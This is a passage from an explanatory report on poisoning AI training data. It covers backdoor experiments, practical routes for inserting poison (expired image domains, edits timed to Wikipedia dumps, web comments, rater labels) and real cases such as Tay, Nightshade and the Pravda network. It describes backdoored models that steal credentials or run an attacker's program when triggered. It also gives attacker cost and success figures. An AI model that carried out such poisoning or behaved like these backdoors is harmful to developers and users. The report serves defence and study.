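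The share of poisoned examples can also affect whether a backdoor stays hidden. In the SilentCall experiments, 36 backdoored models were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned than clean examples stayed within that limit. The other 20 had learned to steal credentials but not to do so only when the trigger was present, which makes them easier to catch.

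There is also at least one exception among attacks that plant a preference through fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

An attacker who wants to teach a model many separate facts may face a minimum share as well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and tested how many a small model remembered, though they were not studying poisoning. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above about 30%, it began to remember them. Above 40%, the model needed about the same number of exposures to each biography whatever the share, but at lower shares the number needed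 rose steeply.

The researchers explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by using its capacity for patterns in the web text, unless the biographies appear often enough to make storing them more useful. A single trigger and response takes up very little capacity, which may be why this limit does not protect against simple backdoors. An attacker trying to insert a large set of false facts could not count on avoiding the limit. However, the experiments used shares of 10% and above, so any threshold at the tiny shares typical of poisoning is an extrapolation.

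### When clean data help the attacker

Adding clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

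Longer training does not explain the difference, because training for the same number of steps on poisoned lists alone had no effect. Too little poison does not explain it either, because training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

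Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. Suppose a model predicts German from two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael, with weights a and w. Every poisoned example has both features, so the poisoned examples require only that a + w = 1. The model can fit them with all the weight on the task (a = 1, w = 0). Clean examples have the task but neither the name nor the German trait, so a must be 0, which makes w = 1.

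The effect extends beyond hidden traces in numbers to a classifier of handwritten digits. With 500 mislabelled images bearing a white patch in its training data, the network misread only 9.8% of other digits with the same patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect in the language model, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

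This qualifies the finding that clean data make no difference. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned request with a harmful request that had no trigger and that the model refused, so the contrast was present at every dataset size. It also means that a curator who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by merging it with clean data.

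### Whether backdoors last

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text after a backdoor that switched the model to German had reached nearly 100% success. Success declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that depended on how they had spaced the poison. They had too few cases to say which spacing lasts longest. In the Llama experiment, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect left after about 100,000 clean examples. Poison placed at the very end also did poorly if the developer lowered the learning rate towards zero, because the last examples then hardly changed the model.

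Clean examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour work much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, but the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well. Safety training routinely covers harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training failed while their other three attacks persisted. They also suggest that their models were too weak to learn the planted behaviour, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

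*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the fullest test of whether a backdoor survives later training. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the finished agent run an attacker's program. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request worked, which gives higher figures than a single attempt would. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, but on only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters.

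With the rare characters, lower doses barely worked. In single runs, 0.01% poison succeeded 0.8% of the time and 0.0005% succeeded 1.4% of the time, a reversal the researchers put down to chance. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. But the documents were shorter and totalled about 500,000 tokens in both words and code, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. So the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining, and an attack that has to survive all later training may need far more.

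Larger models could be easier to poison, however. With the file-path trigger and the same 100 billion tokens, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment is small by commercial standards, so any estimate of how many documents an attacker would need against the largest models is an extrapolation.

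## How poisoned text and images get into training sets

An attacker who has written 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into someone's training set. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could insert poisoned data. They found two weaknesses in datasets that developers were still downloading every month.

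### Images that change after collection

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures from those addresses. Maintainers publish lists because storing the pictures would be expensive or would raise privacy and copyright problems. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can replace the picture at any time, so a developer may download something different from what the maintainers collected. Split-view poisoning is an attack that exploits this difference.

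Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it, so an attacker does not need to break into the website. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They later added three newer datasets, and the table shows six of the thirteen.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
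|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

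The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To estimate how many there would be, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose addresses whose captions already contain the word they want. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For a target word such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 pictures captioned with the word with copies of one unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label for 60% of the targets. In a similar test, they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marked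 as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then flagged 90% of those pictures. Each target required changing only about 0.00025% of the dataset.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, which belonged to a domain speculator and showed advertisements.

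After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, published cryptographic hashes of their images. The most popular download tool, img2dataset, gained an option to check them. LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional because it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

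The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. Both are right, because the protection was well known but almost nobody used it.

### Edits timed for a scheduled copy

Language models learn from Wikipedia more than from most websites. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would probably not last long enough to reach a training set.

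Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which the site publishes twice a month, because it forbids crawling its live pages. If a bad edit is present when the software copies an article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning". Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, but the software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article.

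An edit made too late misses the copy, and one made too early may be gone by then. Suppose the software copies article i at time tᵢ and the attacker edits it at time sᵢ. The expected share of edits that end up in the copy is the average over all articles of

P(nobody reverts the edit between sᵢ and tᵢ) × [1 if sᵢ < tᵢ, otherwise 0]

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's records to estimate how fast volunteers revert edits, without making any edits. They estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of the articles in a downloadable copy of the English Wikipedia. For other languages, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when each article will be copied.

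The 6.5% is the success rate of a single edit. It does not mean an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits rapid editing and blocks abusive accounts. But at that rate, an attacker who needs 250 successful edits would have to make only about 3,800.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each copy until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying process.

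### Comments on ordinary web pages

Both attacks depend on knowing which addresses a dataset contains or when someone will copy them. A general web crawl is less predictable, so an attacker has to place text on many pages and expect to lose most of it. Graf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much would get through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to respectable sites that they do not own. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

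P(page accepts the comment) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(it survives filtering)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The 0.034 is low because most pages do not let strangers comment. Graf and colleagues examined a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training sets, and found 372,883 pages with comment sections, of which 84,429 let people post without an account. The 0.719 is high because extraction software usually keeps comments along with the main text. Filtering is the step most likely to remove a posted comment. The 0.055 for that step applies to Dolma 3, an openly released set of filters and other data-cleaning steps.

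About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most would have no open comment form, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 divided by 0.719 × 0.055), which ordinary spam software could do. At the same rates, one comment on each of the 84,429 open pages in the sample would put about 3,300 poisoned documents into the training data.

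However, comments are short, and the figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged about 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, about 4,200 comments of 100 tokens would have to survive, so the attacker would have to post about 106,000.

Better writing does not seem to help the attacker much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole documents, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the minimum.

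The estimate has several weaknesses, which Graf and colleagues acknowledge:

- AI companies' own crawlers and filters may differ from Common Crawl and Dolma 3.
- Websites may have spam protection that is not visible in the page's code, so the 0.034 may be too high.
- To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted comments only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments.

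The number of pages an attacker would have to try depends heavily on the filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl through three other public pipelines. C4 kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb 8.7% and DCLM-baseline 0.2%. If these rates replace the 0.055, an attacker would have to try about 67,000 pages for C4, 118,000 for FineWeb or 5 million for DCLM-baseline. The last number is very rough because only about four pages survived that pipeline.

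Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also traced unwanted text into a published training set. They searched FineWeb for 36 pages of machine-generated nonsense that Common Crawl had saved from a website designed to trap crawlers, and found one. One in 36 is close to the 3% that their own run of the FineWeb pipeline had kept. Political material has also reached Common Crawl, including pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network that DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) identified.

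### Why advertisements do not work

The text of advertisements rarely reaches a crawler, so buying them is a poor substitute for posting thousands of comments. An advertising slot is usually an empty space in a page's code until the visitor's browser runs a program that fetches the advertisement. Common Crawl saves the code without running it. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

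Some crawlers do run the programs, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots then filled, but about three quarters held a separate embedded page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the main page. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and that text was Google's own suggested links or stray code, which advertisers don't control. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which are part of the page's text but normally need the site owner's approval.

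### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | Documents | What had to survive | Survival rate |
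|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and discard noise. Random characters have no meaning, so the model dropped them, but it kept about two thirds of the planted claims. It also kept the harmful answers in 70% of documents, though usually without the trigger, which in these tests was a meaningless string of letters. A trigger that belongs naturally in the text, such as the file path in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, might survive more often.

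### What the comments do to a model

Claims survived best, so Graf and colleagues tested whether they change a model's preferences. They pretrained models on web text containing comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model preferred the company promoted in the comments, after pretraining and again after instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow instructions). The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

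| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.001% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

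The comments strongly affected the pretrained models. The largest clean model chose the favoured company 52.5% of the time, close to chance, and 0.1% poisoned data raised this to 71.5%. At the lowest dose, larger models shifted more than smaller ones.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift caused by 0.1% poison, while the two largest kept less than 15%. These comments were formatted as labelled exchanges between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Comments without labels affected the pretrained models almost as much, but after instruction tuning they left no shift towards the favoured company in the largest model.

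This suggests that someone who wants a chatbot to favour a brand would gain little from comments alone. However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted preferences in 2024 at the same 0.1% share, and these survived later training. The two teams used different poison and training methods, so it is unclear why their results differ. It is also unclear whether the decline in Graf and colleagues' larger models would continue at commercial sizes.

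Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web data. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text as riskier. Removing all comments would be simplest but would probably also lose useful material such as answers on help forums.

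Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post and look for repetitive comments. Since WordPress runs most of the comment sections, making its default settings stricter would protect many sites. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for languages with little text online, because an attacker can more easily supply a large part of that text. Developers who publish their data pipelines are also more exposed, because an attacker can test poison against the same filters in advance.

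### Contractors and volunteers

Poisoned data for the later stages of training does not have to get through a web crawl, but the attacker needs a way to contribute to a smaller dataset, such as being hired to work on it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which obtained a document stating that some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor who had worked for several AI firms admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. The contractor may have been careless or resentful rather than trying to change a model, but an attacker in the same job would have the same access.

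Raters usually choose between answers that someone else has written, so *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker at this stage can change only the labels that record which answer is better. Changing labels may be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels did so, and others in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor.

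Developers of image generators also crowdsource preferences on a large scale. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that they filter this data for clear preferences, well-written text and variety. An attacker can submit pairs of pictures that meet all three conditions and still teach the model the wrong preference.

Some backdoors need only a few dozen poisoned examples, and one volunteer could supply them all to a fine-tuning dataset that accepts volunteer contributions. The main obstacle is human review, but a reviewer who reads each example separately may not notice that a harmless-looking phrase always appears with the same behaviour.

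### Feedback from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can poison a chatbot's training data by rating its answers, even though they cannot write those answers themselves. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer whenever it is the false one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false statement even when nobody asks it to choose.

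Hillel and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. The false statement was about an invented animal called a wag. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack, and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also contained the question "What is a wag?" As in the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. For a false headline about the stock market, 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the model's choice of the false answer from 34% to 73%.

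The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked an open-ended question about the wag, it kept its original answer with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. But after an attack on computer code with only 200 poisoned ratings, it wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

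They did not test commercial systems, which may have safeguards against this. For example, a company could limit how many ratings from one account enter its training data, though an attacker could open more accounts.

### Model-written and shared data

Developers also train models on text written by other models. Such text can pass on traits that are not visible in it, as the lists of numbers did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. Developers can receive model-written data without knowing it. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI-related projects whom 404 Media interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If the AI tool has a bias, the ratings will have it too, even though the developer paid for human judgement.

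Shared datasets spread poison from any of these sources. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the largest image lists in full, and that other researchers had drawn smaller datasets from them. One of these, LAION-Aesthetics, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en. Anyone who takes over an expired domain on the original list may therefore also control pictures in the smaller datasets, and correcting the original does not automatically correct the datasets drawn from it.

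## Poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

Proving that someone poisoned a real model requires evidence that the person acted deliberately, that their data reached a training set, that a developer trained a model on that set, and that the training changed the model's behaviour. Public cases rarely include all four kinds of evidence.

| Case | Who acted | Data affected | Did a model train on them? | Did training change its behaviour? |
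|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users linked to the forum 4chan | Conversations with a chatbot | Probably | Probably |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Files on a malware-sharing site | Asserted, not shown | Not shown |
| Nightshade, since 2023 | Artists using a free program | Their own images | In experiments | In experiments |
| Pravda network, exposed in 2024 | Pro-Kremlin websites | Millions of web articles | Unknown, though some pages reached a public crawl | Disputed |
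| Poison Fountain, 2026 | An anonymous group | Faulty code left for crawlers | Unknown | Unknown |

### Altered malware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a site where people upload suspicious files to see how many antivirus programs flag them. Developers often train malware detectors on its labels. In 2020, analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The case is now in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American research organisation MITRE.

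The analysts traced the rise to a burst of uploads, according to PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS records. The files had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, but their code was only 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a program called metame to rewrite one original file into many variants. Some variants would not run, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, yet they still counted as the same ransomware.

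An early version of the record, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that several antivirus vendors began classifying the files as ransomware and that the files "poisoned the dataset". The classifications do not establish poisoning, because an antivirus program that recognises the original may flag a close copy without any retraining. To show poisoning, someone would have to compare a detector trained with the variants to one trained without them. The motive is also unclear, because people also rewrite malware to evade antivirus programs.

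Attackers could poison malware detectors through the labels that antivirus engines produce. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to harmless programs, which led the engines to label the programs as malware. Detectors trained on those labels could then learn the error.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, in March 2016. Earlier chatbots followed scripts, but Tay's conversations could change how it talked. According to PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, 4chan users coordinated a campaign of abusive tweets at Tay. Tay then began to write similar tweets.

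The actors, their intent and the change in behaviour are clearer in the Tay case than in any of the others, but the mechanism is uncertain. If Microsoft's software updated Tay's model from its conversations, this was poisoning. But a chatbot can also produce abuse by repeating a sentence at a user's request or by retrieving and reusing stored messages, neither of which changes the model's parameters. ATLAS treats Tay as a system that learned from its users, so at least part of the change was probably poisoning, though some of the offensive tweets may have been only repeated or retrieved text.

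### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed what is now known as the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The text of the audit in the AI Incident Database also cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites publish only material copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

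The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suspected that the network was writing for machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers were careful to write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

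Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, asking four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to narrow questions, which either came from NewsGuard or closely matched Pravda stories, and nearly all came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers concluded that the cause was mostly "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

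They have good evidence that search was involved, because a chatbot that links to a page has usually just looked it up. Their argument against poisoning is weaker. They expected successful grooming to affect answers to all kinds of questions, but poison that teaches a false belief should also work best where there is little clean text to compete with it. Both explanations therefore predict errors on obscure topics. The 17 answers that supported a false claim without a Pravda link could have come from training or other websites, or the model could have made them up. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and that they could not rule out this last possibility.

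How quickly a chatbot repeats a false claim can sometimes show whether the claim came from training data or live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the paper's title, they almost certainly found the page through live search, since a developer is very unlikely to have collected it, trained on it and released the model within a day. The Pravda sites have been online for years, so chatbots could have picked up their claims either way. A better test would be to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the network published a particular claim.

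Some of the network's pages reached Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. The developers of *TildeOpen*, a language model for European languages, removed the network's domains from their training data. They write in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that they know of no earlier developer who had filtered out Russian state propaganda.

Removing propaganda sites may not remove the claims they spread. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives.

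### Nightshade

Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters an artist's picture so that a model trained on it learns to draw the wrong thing. For Nightshade, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) adapted the clean-label method that Shafahi and colleagues had used against classifiers.

An attacker can slightly change a picture of a dog until an image model's internal representation of it resembles that of a typical cat picture the model has generated. The altered picture still looks like a dog and is captioned as one, so a model trained on enough of these pictures generates cats when asked for dogs.

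The researchers trained one image generator from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 altered pictures were usually enough to corrupt a concept. In Stable Diffusion XL, that many corrupted 85% of the pictures generated for the targeted concept, 76% for the most closely related concepts (such as "puppy" when the target was "dog"), and only 5% for distant ones.

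For the model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept and related concepts, averaging about 2% of them, whereas the number needed in the text backdoor experiments was constant. This fits the idea that the proportion of poisoned data matters when clean data affect the same behaviour as the poison. In a collection of 600 million pictures that the researchers examined, about 624,000 related to dragons. At 2%, artists would need about 12,500 altered pictures of dragons to affect a model trained from scratch on the whole collection, though this estimate extrapolates from a much smaller model.

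Shan and colleagues also found that poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each left Stable Diffusion XL barely able to draw anything. Those 25,000 altered pictures would make up a fifth of the data in an update that also included 100,000 clean ones. An uncoordinated group of artists is unlikely to poison a fifth of a large web scrape.

Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. By 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that hinders the copying of an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge. These figures do not show how many altered pictures entered commercial training sets, and the published successes were attacks on models that the researchers trained themselves.

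Nightshade's availability is also a weakness, because anyone can use it to make altered pictures for training a detector. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*. Their detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and it could also remove the alterations. Developers who can clean altered pictures can still use them, which weakens Shan and colleagues' argument that detection would serve artists by leading developers to leave those pictures out.

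Timing also puts artists at a disadvantage. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that artists cannot control what happens to a picture after they publish it, including how someone processes it or which model they then use. A developer can keep an old copy until a better removal tool appears. Nightshade's makers warned that it was unlikely to stay effective for long (MediaNama, 2024). They said they aimed to raise the cost of training on unlicensed work, and screening billions of pictures does add some cost.

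### Poison Fountain and organised falsehoods

Poison Fountain, which an anonymous group launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links find a nearly endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. According to Futurism, one insider told the news site The Register that the group's members work for major American AI companies.

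One sign of uptake is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on written by a volunteer that inserts the hidden links into sites running popular forum software. By default, it also tells crawlers not to visit the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction collect the code.

It is not known whether any model has learned from this code. Some of it may well end up in training data, as a page from another crawler trap did in the FineWeb dataset. But Poison Fountain is meant to cause general damage, which the working code in a model's training data tends to counteract. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not apply here, because that backdoor had a trigger that appeared nowhere in the clean data. Supporters of poisoning sometimes miss this difference. For example, three academics at Monash University, in an article republished by Stuff (2026), cite the finding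 as if 250 documents could damage a model's answers in general.

A Reddit group called r/poisonai invents stories for AI systems to repeat. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error to both the group, which had long joked about Vance's supposed death, and the software's poor handling of its sources. The false claim reached DuckDuckGo's users through search, and there is no evidence that the group's stories changed a model's parameters.

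### Self-defence, protest and harm to others

Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, likened it to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to deter a thief at work, as quoted in The Week's *Nightshade*. The comparison holds only if the poison harms nobody except those who take the artwork. Shan and colleagues add that artists have few other defences, since developers can ignore opt-out lists and nobody can check whether they do. Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, calls poisoning "an innovative solution" where technology companies intrude on the moral rights of artists and users.

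The Monash academics compare poisoning to civil disobedience and to sabotage by workers in labour disputes. They accept that it may break American or British computer-misuse laws, but argue that serious injustice can justify breaking the law. Poison Fountain's members justify their project by the danger they see in AI. The insider told The Register that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so "what's left is weapons."

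Critics question both the results and the choice of victims. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, finds it hard to see these methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Foerster and colleagues worry that artists may publish more freely because of "a false sense of protection" (TU Darmstadt, *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25*, 2025).

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of harm to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than a large company's. "Making AI worse will not somehow make the future better," it concludes. The Monash academics similarly concede that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may mislead its users before it harms its developer.

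The essay *Mess AI* proposes corrupting training data to prevent superintelligence, partly because this requires no agreement between countries or companies. The essay acknowledges that the corruption would also make it harder to build an AI that shares human values, and calls the plan "not a very good idea", though better than the alternatives.

The hot-sauce argument is much stronger for Nightshade than for the other projects. An altered picture does nothing unless a developer copies it, although the damage can then spread to related concepts and affect everyone who uses the model. Invented news on Reddit can mislead human readers straight away. If faulty code did change a model, similar faults could end up in software used by people who have never heard of the dispute.

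### Tampering at suppliers and dataset hosts

There appears to be no well-known, confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone secretly altering training data at a supplier or dataset host. Recent warnings rely on other evidence. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites laboratory studies, and ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* also cites the Pravda network.

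A possible exception is an ATLAS entry contributed by the security company Trend Micro, which describes it as "a real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted model. But ATLAS also includes "realistic red teaming exercises" (MITRE, 2024), so an entry there does not prove that a criminal was involved.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A good backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged, so the developer may never look for it. Outsiders can seldom check, because most companies do not publish their training data. A supplier that discovers tampering risks losing customers by disclosing it, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of coming to light, there would be about a 60% chance of hearing nothing after ten of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against crude sabotage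 that makes a popular model visibly worse, because that would be much harder to hide.

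## Keeping a repository unaltered and up to date

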